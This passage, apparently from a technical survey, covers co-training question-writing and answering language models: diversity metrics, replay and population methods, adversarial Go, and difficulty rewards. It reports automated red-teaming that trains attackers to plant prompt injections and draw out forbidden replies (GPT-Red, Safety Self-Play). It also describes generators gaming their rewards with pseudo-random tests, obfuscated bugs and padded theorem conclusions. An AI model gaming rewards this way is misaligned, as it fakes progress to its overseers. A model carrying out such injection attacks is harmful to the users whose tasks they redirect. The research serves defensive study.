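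A developer who grades probes one at a time will not notice a collapse, because each repeated probe may be excellent. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning in general, and adds that a language model used as a judge can detect some of the repetition if its instructions ask it to assess variety. Measures that compare probes with one another have blind spots of their own:

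| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | Shared word sequences | The same test in different words |
| Average embedding distance | Typical similarity of two probes | Collapse onto a few unrelated kinds |
| Number of clusters | Groups of similar probes | How unevenly the generator uses them |
| Vendi score | Effective number of kinds, from embeddings | Differences that the embedding ignores |
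| Model judge | Whether two probes are equivalent | Anything the judge misunderstands |

Self-BLEU did not show the early collapse that Dineen and colleagues observed. It stayed flat throughout, as did the share of problems whose embeddings were far from those of all earlier problems. But the Vendi score and the randomness of the challenger's word choices stopped changing after the second iteration.

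Average distance can hide a large loss of variety. If a generator uses $k$ unrelated kinds of probe equally often, two random probes have a distance of 0 with probability $1/k$ and 1 otherwise, so the average is $1-1/k$. Ten kinds score 0.9 and a thousand score 0.999, so a drop from a thousand to ten is easy to overlook. The average is even more misleading when embeddings point in opposite directions. *ProteinZero* (2025), which penalises average similarity when training a model to design proteins, notes that this may fail to penalise a symmetric collapse onto a few kinds. For example, two opposite kinds used equally often have an average similarity of zero, the same as perfect variety.

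Cluster counts avoid this problem but depend on how similar two probes must be to count as one kind. As Kwon and colleagues required greater similarity, the number of kinds kept rising for the GFlowNet methods but soon levelled off for most of the others. The ranking of the methods was therefore more informative than any single count, such as 134.

Any of these measures becomes less reliable once the generator is rewarded for it. A generator can lower its Self-BLEU by paraphrasing, or raise its embedding distance with irrelevant details, needless complexity or gibberish. Multiplying the bonus by difficulty, as Prism does, prevents useless probes from earning it but can still distort the choice among usable ones. For example, an ideally difficult problem in a cluster with an average count earns about 2.8. A problem the solver gets right 55% of the time gets only half the difficulty credit,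 but it earns 3.0 if its cluster is empty.

Checking the result therefore requires a measure that the generator was not optimising. Mishra measured Prism's coverage with the same embeddings and clusters that the reward used, and acknowledged that an independent check would be stronger. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o's judgements as well as their own embeddings. Vocabulary dropout adds no reward for variety, so the higher Vendi scores that Dineen and colleagues found (an increase of about 15 in the effective number of kinds of problem) are harder to attribute to gaming.

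## Preventing cycles and forgetting with replay and populations

An answerer can forget how to handle probes that the generator no longer produces, even when each batch contains varied probes. Developers can store old probes and replay them during training, or store old versions of the models and train against a population of them.

### Three answerers that go round in a circle

Suppose training can turn a biography writer into any of three versions, each careful about different details, and the generator can attack dates, job titles or places. The probes succeed at these rates:

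| | Dates | Job titles | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Version B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Version C | 100% | 0% | 50% |

If the models take turns, each training until it reaches its best response to the other's latest version, they repeat the same three steps for ever. Suppose the answerer starts as A. The generator learns to attack job titles, and the answerer becomes C, which resists those attacks completely. The generator then switches to dates, and the answerer becomes B. Finally, the generator switches to places, and the answerer becomes A again. Each update looks like progress, because every answerer update cuts the generator's success rate from 100% to 0% and every generator update restores it to 100%.

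Game theorists call such a game non-transitive. Each new version beats the opponent it trained against, but no version is better than the others overall. In the two-topic game, the models circled because of how they took gradient steps. Here every update is a perfect best response, so better optimisation would not stop the cycling.

Training against the whole history does help. If the generator uses dates, job titles and places equally often, all three versions of the answerer fail half the time, so the answerer gains nothing by switching between them. If the answerer picks one of its three versions at random for each question, the generator gains nothing by switching either. This even mixture is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A real network may do better than the table allows, because training on all three kinds of probe at once could teach it to get all three details right.

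### Fictitious play

Brown introduced fictitious play in 1951 as a way to compute equilibria. In each round, each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past choices. In the same year, Julia Robinson proved that these averages converge to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game.

Suppose the three-version game starts with version A facing a probe about dates, and ties go to whichever option comes first in the table. The answerer then uses A for one round, B for three, C for five and A for seven, with each stretch two rounds longer than the last. The generator cycles through dates, job titles and places in step with the answerer. After 100 rounds, the answerer has used A 40 times, B 27 times and C 33 times. After 10,000 rounds, the shares are 34.0%, 32.7% and 33.3%. Against a version drawn at random from these rounds, the best kind of probe succeeds 53.5% of the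 time after 100 rounds and 50.3% after 10,000.

The models keep cycling, but more slowly, while the record approaches the even mixture. A developer who kept only the last version would still have an answerer that fails completely against one kind of probe.

The excess over 50% shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves a matching bound for a large family of rock-paper-scissors games in which both players start alike. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play would converge at least this fast in every zero-sum game. Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample in 2014, but it relied on ties being broken in the least helpful way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a counterexample that doesn't depend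 on tie-breaking. Each player has ten actions, no ties occur after the first round, and play converges no faster than $t^{-1/3}$.

*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs, for every whole number $k\ge2$, a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which the distance from equilibrium shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$. The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly adds actions that let play follow a long stretch of the smaller game, then reset it for another stretch. With 76 actions per player, $k$ is 8, so halving the distance takes 256 times as many rounds. The proof assistant Lean has checked the construction. Robinson's guarantee still holds, but it implies no useful speed that applies to every game.

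The guarantee also depends on the game being zero-sum. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum, three-by-three variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges.

With language models, each round would mean training a new best response against a sample of all earlier opponents. Even 100 rounds would take a lot of compute, and the trained models would only approximate best responses. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that a finite training budget ends each model's training early and fills the population with under-trained policies.

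### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play weights old strategies by how often they appeared. The double oracle method instead works out which mixture of them would be best, as Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, explain in their survey:

1. Start with a few strategies for each side and tabulate the payoffs between them.
2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of this restricted game.
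3. Find each side's best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture, searching all possible strategies.
4. Stop if neither side can gain. Otherwise, add the new strategies to the table and repeat.

If the biography game starts with only version A and probes about dates, the first pass adds version B and probes about job titles. In this two-by-two game, B does better than A against both kinds of probe, and job titles do better than dates against both versions, so the equilibrium is B against job titles. The second pass adds version C and probes about places. The table is now complete, its equilibrium is the exact even mixture, and the method stops.

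In this example, the method had to add every strategy, which is its worst case. Bighashdel and colleagues state that the method always reaches an equilibrium in a finite game, but they cite a proof that it needs exponentially many passes in some games with hidden information.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the idea to neural networks with a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each strategy is a complete trained policy. Developers use reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response in step 3, and they estimate the payoffs from sample games. In step 2, they can use any rule for weighting the saved policies. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the endless circle from the table, equal weights give a form of fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle.

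PSRO is attractive for co-training because it freezes a new policy's opponents while that policy trains, so the policy's objective changes only between rounds.

Each round requires training two new models and adding entries to the payoff table. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ versions per side adds $2k+1$ pairings. Twenty answerers and twenty generators make 400 pairings, and testing each on 200 probes would take 80,000 graded answers. Developers must also store all 40 models, although small adapters on a shared base would take much less space.

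The guarantee weakens when the best responses are approximate. Bighashdel and colleagues say that PSRO with equilibrium weights still converges in finite games if the search has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. But *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) says that learning best responses takes a lot of data and may not produce good ones. If training finds no better attack, the answerers may have reached equilibrium, or the search may have been too weak.

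Equilibrium weights can also make the next policy too narrow. After the first pass in the example, all the weight was on B. A generator trained only against B could stop working against A. To guard against this, the method in the original PSRO paper gives every saved policy a minimum share of the training games.

Sampling old versions as opponents takes less compute than calculating an equilibrium. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a league of strong players, deliberately flawed players and saved checkpoints of the agent. The checkpoints are useful because the agent plays in different styles during training, including some that nobody thought to write by hand.

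### Replaying old probes

Storing probes takes far less space than storing models, but an old generator can produce new probes adapted to the current answerer.

Stored probes also become outdated. If a buffer keeps a uniform sample of everything the generator has written, at step 1,000 half of its probes come from the first 500 steps. The answerer may pass most of these every time, and under GRPO, probes it always passes contribute nothing to the reward gradient. Keeping only recent probes avoids this but brings back the forgetting.

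Damani and colleagues train their discriminator on batches in which half of the model-written texts come from a buffer of recent outputs and half from a uniform sample of all earlier ones. The discriminator therefore keeps training on older patterns that the answerer might return to. Only outputs that pass the automatic check enter either buffer. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of replay.

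Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, try to replay only what the model still gets wrong. Their system, Safety Self-Play, uses one model as both attacker and defender. A judge scores each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), and the rewards of the two roles always add up to 1. If the defender's reward falls below a threshold, the attack enters a pool. If the attacker's reward does, the harmful request it was working from enters another pool, so that the attacker can try again. Training draws the items with the highest priority, which for item $i$ is

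$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}.$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the item's last recorded reward, $n_i$ is the number of times training has replayed it, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours failures, and the second favours items that have rarely been replayed. The text defines $N$ as the number of items in the pool, but the pseudocode lists it as the total number of replays. With $c=0.5$ and $N=1{,}000$, an item with a reward of 0.25 has a priority of 2.06 before its first replay and 1.19 after eight replays with no change in reward.

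At each replay, the current model produces a new response, and the reward for that response replaces the old one. An item leaves the pool once its reward reaches the threshold. This reduces the bias towards outdated probes by removing those the model has learned to handle.

Keeping only current failures in the pool can also cause forgetting to return. Suppose the biography writer is version C, which handles every probe about job titles. Those probes leave the pool as training revisits them, while probes about dates stay and push the answerer towards B. But B fails on half of the job-title probes, and the pool no longer contains any. Training on this pool can therefore cycle just as training against the latest generator does. The attacker's pool stops being selective as the defender improves, because nearly every attack fails and so nearly every request enters the pool.

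Wang and colleagues tested the system with six kinds of attack from outside the game. These are the average success rates:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.7% | 81.3% | 68.4% | 74.9% |
| Self-play without replay | 5.1% | 9.4% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Replay without the priority rule | 4.2% | 8.4% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Full system | 2.0% | 6.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |

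Self-play without replay accounts for most of the improvement. Replay lowers the attack success rate by a further one to three percentage points, which is more than half of what remained for Qwen and Llama. The Vicuna figure is uncertain, because the ablation gives a success rate of 10.1% for one attack where the main results give 5.1%. Replayed items are added to the normal batch, so some of the gain could come from extra training. A lower success rate for outside attacks also doesn't show whether the model had been forgetting its own earlier probes.

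### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) applies the population idea at a much larger scale. The paper describes an attacker that learns to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while doing a task for somebody else, and to draw out replies that safety rules forbid. Training the attacker used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented training run devoted to the safety of language models.

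Both sides start as models that already reason well. Each iteration then has seven steps:

1. Draw a task, with its conversation and files, and choose a defender.
2. Choose where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call, and give the attacker a goal, such as deleting files.
3. Let the attacker try out drafts on the defender and submit a final version. The trial runs do not count towards training.
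4. Check that the attack is legitimate. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue from that point.
6. Compute a reward for each side.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

The rewards are usually asymmetric. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal within the rules, while the defender earns one only if it ignores the attack and finishes its original task. If the defender resists by abandoning the task, neither side earns anything, which removes much of the incentive to refuse everything. This also makes the game non-zero-sum, so Robinson's theorem doesn't apply.

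In the tasks about forbidden replies, by contrast, a rubric measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it. The score does not penalize needless refusals, so any protection against overcaution has to come from other training tasks.

Wallace and colleagues studied the training dynamics in smaller experiments. The attacker was an internal model without refusal training, and the defender was a small model from the GPT-5 series that had to follow higher-priority instructions despite the attacker's message. The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose, then dipped as the defender learned to resist the latest strategy. More complex attacks appeared only later in training.

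They also trained defenders against two frozen attackers. One wrote attacks from a prompt alone, and the other could test and refine its drafts on the defender, as GPT-Red does. Robustness to held-out attacks rose fastest and ended highest when the attacker kept learning, so continued learning apparently gave the attacker something that refining drafts alone did not.

The rises and dips in the success rate could come from steady progress or from a cycle like the one in the biography game. To find out which, Wallace and colleagues tested saved attackers against saved defenders from the whole run. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every defender, early or late. In the biography game, by contrast, a generator that has just learned to attack dates always beats version C and never beats version B. Wallace and colleagues' attacker therefore seems to have kept its older skills,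 at least on the task they tested.

An attacker that trained alone against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and was more likely to fall back on a few strategies. In preliminary self-play runs, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks even though its single defender was also learning. Using many defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for each model's particular weakness. Wallace and colleagues report these findings without data. They differ somewhat from the results for Self-RedTeam, where a single learning defender kept the attacker's tactics varied.

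In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Successful attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender. There was no comparable attacker trained against a single defender, so we can't tell how much the number of defenders contributed. Because all nine defenders were frozen, the experiment also provides little evidence about whether training stays stable when a whole population is learning.

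For the final run, GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a set of OpenAI's past models. According to the paper's summary, the defenders trained at the same time, but the description of this run doesn't make clear which of them kept learning. GPT-5.6, the production model, then trained on attacks that GPT-Red had generated, so its robustness is better evidence that a strong attacker is useful than that co-training is stable.

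The paper omits most of what another team would need to reproduce the training. It gives no learning rates, KL penalties or batch sizes, and doesn't report how often each defender appeared. It mentions tests for excessive refusal but doesn't give their results, so readers can't tell whether the asymmetric rewards prevented it.

### Nine rounds of defence in Go

Tests between saved models reveal only the weaknesses that a saved attacker can exploit. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) shows how much these tests can miss. It studied KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. An earlier adversary had beaten KataGo in 97% of games by exploiting a kind of position that human amateurs learn to handle easily.

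KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and the updated program never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the updated program, and the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This took 8% as much compute as the defence.

They then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could reliably beat the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. A new adversary then trained against a frozen copy of the improved program. KataGo's training data included games from all earlier rounds, so it worked like a replay buffer.

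Replay worked as intended. When KataGo could examine at least 16 positions before each move, each new version usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds. The adversaries could also beat earlier versions of KataGo. By the standard of the checkpoint comparison for GPT-Red, both sides were making real progress and showed no sign of cycling.

The final version was still easy to exploit. The ninth adversary won 42% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that never faced the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the compute spent training the final KataGo. It won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, which is already enough for superhuman play, but only 4% at 4,096 positions, so the nine rounds had made some attacks harder. A program with a different network architecture also lost 78%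 of its games to an adversary trained against it.

Most of the reliable attacks exploited variations of the same weakness. The variations look much alike to a human, but what KataGo learned about one didn't carry over well to the next. Replay can preserve a defence only against attacks already found in training, and over the nine rounds the adversaries used 18 times as much compute to find them as the defence used.

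Tseng and colleagues suggest more efficient ways to search for attacks, and population methods such as PSRO. Results from another two-player game suggest that a population may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that population methods generally produced agents that were harder to exploit than their starting policy, but a newly trained opponent still succeeded against the PSRO agent 97% of the time on one side of the game and 88% on the other.

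That test used only the highest-rated agent from each method, whereas PSRO's guarantee applies to the whole mixture. Developers who deploy a single answerer therefore can't rely on it. They would have to train that answerer against the full range of saved generators and then test it against a new one.

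## Rewarding probes of useful difficulty

Varied probes and a good replay buffer help little if the probes are too hard or too easy for the answerer to learn from. A generator rewarded only when the answerer fails does best by writing probes that nobody could answer, such as a mathematics problem with contradictory conditions. Under GRPO, the answerer learns nothing from such probes, and once every probe is impossible, the generator also stops learning and training can stall indefinitely.

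Rewarding useful difficulty is mostly relevant to schemes in which a probe can be impossible to answer well. A red-teaming defender can always decline a harmful request, and a biography writer can always leave out a doubtful claim, but a solver has no such option when a challenger sets it an impossible problem.

### Regret

Researchers encountered impossible probes years before they co-trained language models. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal in a maze while an adversary placed the walls. An adversary rewarded only when the agent failed could earn that reward by walling off the goal.

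The PAIRED system adds a second agent, the antagonist, on the adversary's side. The agent it is meant to train is called the protagonist. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score in a maze minus the protagonist's. This approximates the protagonist's regret, which is the gap between its score and the best achievable one. If a stronger answerer solves a probe 80% of the time and the current answerer solves it 30% of the time, the probe has a regret of 0.5. Impossible probes have a regret of 0 because both answerers fail, and so do trivial ones because both succeed. If quick solutions also earn slightly more, regret is highest for the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, so the mazes should become harder gradually.

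Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret at a Nash equilibrium if the adversary and antagonist jointly play a best response. Not every Nash equilibrium meets this condition. Suppose neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can solve any maze, and the adversary builds only impossible ones. None of the three can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but leaving it requires the adversary and antagonist to change together.

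On two difficult human-designed mazes, the PAIRED agent reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. An agent trained against a purely hostile adversary did so in 10% and 0%, and one trained on random mazes never did.

The learned adversary was hard to train, however. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that it often settled on a narrow range of sparse mazes. In a car-racing task, the protagonist fell so far behind that the antagonist could beat it on very simple tracks. Those tracks had high regret, so the adversary kept producing them, and after five million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive round them. Regret therefore ensures that a probe is solvable, but not that the answerer can learn from it.

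Mediratta and colleagues added an entropy bonus to PAIRED and trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. Over 12 test mazes, the average success rate was 24% for the original PAIRED, 45% with the entropy bonus alone, 18% with imitation alone and 59% with both. Robust PLR, which generates mazes at random instead of with a learned adversary and keeps those with high estimated regret, reached 64%. With both changes, PAIRED performed roughly as well as Robust PLR.

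Methods like Robust PLR have to estimate regret, because the best achievable score in a complex task is unknown. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates in a simulated robot-navigation task. Neither reliably identified the levels that the agent solved only sometimes, and much of the training was on levels that the agent had already mastered. True regret worked well in settings simple enough to compute it. For other settings, they scored each level by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. By default, their method tries the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and draws half of the training levels from those. It outperformed the regret-based methods in four environments.

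### Aiming for a solve rate

Most language-model systems base the generator's reward on the answerer's solve rate instead of regret. One such reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds and so gives the answerer something to reinforce, and $1-p$ is the room left for improvement. The product is greatest at $p=\tfrac12$.

R-Zero's reward, $1-2\,|\hat p-\tfrac12|$ minus the repetition penalty, peaks at the same point. As Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, explain, the system has no answer key, so $\hat p$ is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. After a round of challenger training, the challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains only on those with three to seven matching answers. With Qwen3-4B, removing this filter lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1% to 47.4% and the average on general reasoning from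 31.2% to 26.7%. (Huang and colleagues describe the second drop as more than six points, but their table shows 4.5.)

The reward made the questions harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the solver saved after the first round correctly answered 59% of that round's questions but only 47% of the third round's. However, the majority answer was wrong increasingly often, which made some of the later questions of little use.

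Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target with a bound from earlier work. It states that the KL divergence between the current solver and its ideal version is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. If the ideal solver is the current one tilted towards correct answers, the divergence is exactly

$$\log\!\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big)-\frac{p}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$ and $p=\tfrac12$, the exact divergence is 4.3, below the supposed lower bound of 12.5, so the bound fails for weak penalties. At this $\beta$, the divergence is largest when the solver is right about 10% of the time.

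A better reason to aim for solve rates near 50% is that the solver's update is largest there. If one weight sets the log-odds of a correct answer, the expected policy gradient is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the solve rate. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the update is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A question with a solve rate of 10% then produces 60% of the largest possible update, although R-Zero's reward for it is 0.2. With large enough groups of answers, the exact solve rate therefore matters less than that reward implies.

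*Absolute Zero* (2025) introduced a different rule for a model that writes and solves its own programming tasks. The generator earns one minus the solve rate, or zero if every attempt fails, which favours hard tasks but not those that seem impossible. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rule to train one model both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. A bug that fails automatic checks earns −1, and a valid bug earns −0.8 if all or none of the repair attempts succeed. Otherwise, a valid bug earns $1-1.8s$, where $s$ is the observed solve rate. According to Yu and colleagues, SPICE, which writes questions from documents, uses a bell-curve reward that peaks when the variance of the answers matches that of an evenly split set.

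These are the rewards for a valid probe when the answerer makes eight attempts, leaving out R-Zero's repetition penalty:

| Correct attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SPICE | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | −0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.58 | −0.80 |

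Absolute Zero's rule is closely related to regret. If at least one attempt succeeds, the best attempt scores 1 and the average attempt scores $s$, so the reward $1-s$ is the gap between them. If every attempt fails, the reward and the gap are both zero. The answerer's own best attempt replaces PAIRED's antagonist, so there is no need to train a second agent. But a solvable probe gets no reward if every attempt at it fails.

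### The number of samples sets the difficulty

In the table, Absolute Zero's reward is highest for a single success. It might seem that the generator should aim for the lowest solve rate above zero. But the generator can influence only the probability $p$ that an attempt succeeds, not how many of the eight attempts do. On average, one minus the observed solve rate is $1-p$. The rule withholds a reward of 1 whenever all eight attempts fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^8$. The expected reward is therefore

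$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $8(1-p)^7=1$, so the best target is $p=1-8^{-1/7}\approx0.26$, with an expected reward of 0.65. A probe with $p=0.05$ would have an expected reward of only 0.29, because all eight attempts would fail about two-thirds of the time.

With $n$ attempts, the best target success rate is $1-n^{-1/(n-1)}$, or about $(\ln n)/n$ for large $n$. With 64 attempts, it is about 0.06. A developer who increases the number of attempts to measure difficulty more accurately therefore also rewards the generator for writing much harder probes. This can backfire if the answerer still trains on groups of eight, since only 41% of groups would contain both a success and a failure at $p=0.06$, compared with 91% at $p=0.26$. R-Zero's target stays at one half for any number of samples because its reward is symmetric.

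The harsher penalties in Self-play SWE-RL do not change the target. With a penalty of $\alpha$ for bugs that are always or never repaired, the expected reward of a valid bug is

$$(1+\alpha)\big[(1-p)-(1-p)^8\big]-\alpha.$$

This is the earlier expression scaled and shifted by constants, so it still peaks at 0.26. Wei and colleagues read a value of about 0.2 from their graph. The penalty matters only relative to the −1 for invalid bugs.

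The peak in average reward is also broad. Under Absolute Zero's rule, probes with solve rates of 15% and 40% both earn about 0.58 on average, only 0.07 below the maximum. Individual rewards at the peak have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the generator needs many samples to learn which difficulty earns more on average.

This may explain why Wei and colleagues' model repaired software almost as well when they replaced the difficulty reward with one that only checked whether a bug was valid. They suggest that the solve rate is too weak and noisy a signal. Because one model played both roles, its bugs could still change as its repair skills improved. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play worked less well, so generating new bugs helped even though rewarding their difficulty hardly did. The validity check may have mattered more than the difficulty reward, since *Survive or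 Collapse* (2026) reports that removing a data gate, a filter that controls which probes enter training, caused collapse under every reward design.

### Reaching the target without teaching anything

A sufficiently capable generator could hold the solve rate at its ideal value without teaching the answerer anything. Wei and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

The more direct way is to add randomness. A generator that writes the tests for a program could include one that passes 26% of the time, whatever the program does. Requiring tests to be deterministic doesn't prevent this, because the test can compute a pseudo-random number from the text of the submitted solution. Different solutions then pass or fail as if by chance. Even if developers fix the tests, the generator can put the random failure in the software and obscure the code so that the answerer can't find it. The answerer can't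 improve on such a probe, and the generator earns its maximum expected reward every time.

A generator with less freedom can adjust one narrow parameter. If long multiplication is hard for the answerer, the generator can keep lengthening the numbers as the answerer improves. The generator can also chain unrelated tasks and require the answerer to solve all of them. If the answerer solves each task 76% of the time, it solves a chain of five 25% of the time. If it improves to 90% on each, a chain of 13 brings the rate back to 25%. The answerer learns something at first, but only about one kind of task, and it eventually reaches a limit. Wei and colleagues call such a generator a "tunnel-vision" challenger.

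For this reason, they advise against training the generator until it fully exploits its reward. They suggest basing its probes on large and varied collections of real material, such as code repositories or documents, and keeping the generator close to the strategy in its original instructions. The generator could still learn to write valid probes and roughly judge their difficulty. They also advise against using self-play to improve natural language unless training stays tied to human language, because two models can communicate well in a code that people don't understand.

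Real material helped in Wei and colleagues' experiments. When they simply asked the model to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes. It produced better training data when they asked it to remove substantial pieces of code or to reverse changes recorded in the project's history.

Yu and colleagues found a similar benefit when they modified R-Zero. They showed the challenger up to five human-written examples at a time and trained the solver on human and generated questions of medium difficulty. With examples from a pool of about 11,600, Qwen3-8B averaged 56.7% on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for R-Zero, and it plateaued later. Because the solver also trained directly on the human questions, some of the gain may have come from them rather than from a better challenger.

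### A guide that scores the problems

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness by adding a quality judgement to the reward. Its system, SGS, tries to prove a fixed set of 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. The generator can't use random tests in Lean, but it can still make theorems difficult in ways that don't help the system learn.

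SGS uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs. In each iteration, a generator called the Conjecturer reads each unsolved theorem and writes a simpler one that should help prove it. The Solver attempts each original and new theorem eight times. The third copy, the Guide, scores the new theorems and doesn't train during self-play.

The Conjecturer's reward is the product of a difficulty score and the Guide's score. The difficulty score is one minus the solve rate, but it is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide rates three things: relevance to the unsolved theorem from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether any premises are redundant (0 or 1). Its score is

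$$\text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy}),$$

with a minimum of zero. A complexity rating of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. A directly useful theorem (relevance 4) with a fairly simple conclusion (complexity 1) and no redundant premises scores 6 out of a possible 8. If the Conjecturer adds several unrelated alternatives to its conclusion, the score falls to 0.

That penalty was important. Without the Guide, more than 80% of the generated theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. Their conclusions were also nearly ten times as long. Adding alternatives is an effective way to exploit a difficulty reward, because it can never make a true theorem false but does make it harder to read and prove. Without the Guide, the Conjecturer produced far more theorems of suitable difficulty, but the Solver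 proved fewer of the original theorems.

To compare long runs, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of original theorems that the Solver had proved at least once, and estimated where it would level off. The estimate was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. That difference is small, since the estimated limit had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. The measured results, in which the system with the Guide was ahead throughout training, and the quality of the theorems are stronger evidence for the Guide.

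Two other variants did worse:

- A frozen Conjecturer still improved on ordinary reinforcement learning without generated theorems. But the Solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote, so fewer and fewer were useful for training.
- A Conjecturer that never saw the unsolved theorems, and had no Guide, wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty but gave no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning.

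Showing the Conjecturer what it was supposed to help with therefore mattered more than adding the Guide. Over a long run, the full system proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, although it had about twice as many attempts.

The Guide can still give 4 out of 8 to an unrelated theorem with a simple conclusion and no redundant premises, because the formula adds points for neatness. Bailey and colleagues tuned the Guide's instructions by inspecting generated theorems and instructing it to penalise the flaws they found, so it may miss flaws that appear only later. They expect that harder problems will require the Guide to learn during training too.

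### When the solver becomes too predictable

A difficulty reward also depends on the answerer's outputs varying. If the Solver writes nearly the same proof every time, almost every theorem has an observed solve rate of 0 or 1, and the Conjecturer gets no reward for either.

Bailey and colleagues observed this when they trained the Solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares answers within a group. The Solver's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, collapsed quickly. Solve rates then bunched at the two extremes, and the Conjecturer stopped learning. The estimated limit for SGS was essentially the same as for CISPO trained without generated theorems.

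Their main system avoids the problem by training the Solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it solves at most half the time. This keeps the Solver from becoming more certain about theorems it has already mastered. The Solver's entropy remained stable, and the Conjecturer kept receiving a range of rewards. Bailey and colleagues think group-based methods could also work with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

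### Equal solve rates, unequal value

Two well-written problems with the same solve rate can still differ in how much they help. The most direct way to find out is to train a copy of the solver on new problems and measure whether it improves on a reference set. A system called SOAR does this, but it takes many extra training runs. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the improvement from gradients instead. Let $g$ be the gradient of the solver's loss on a correct solution to the new problem, and let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the same for reference problems. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the new problem lowers the reference loss by about

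$$\eta\,\langle g,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle.$$

The generator's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so a large gradient alone doesn't increase a problem's reward. Problems that the solver always or never solves remain ineligible.

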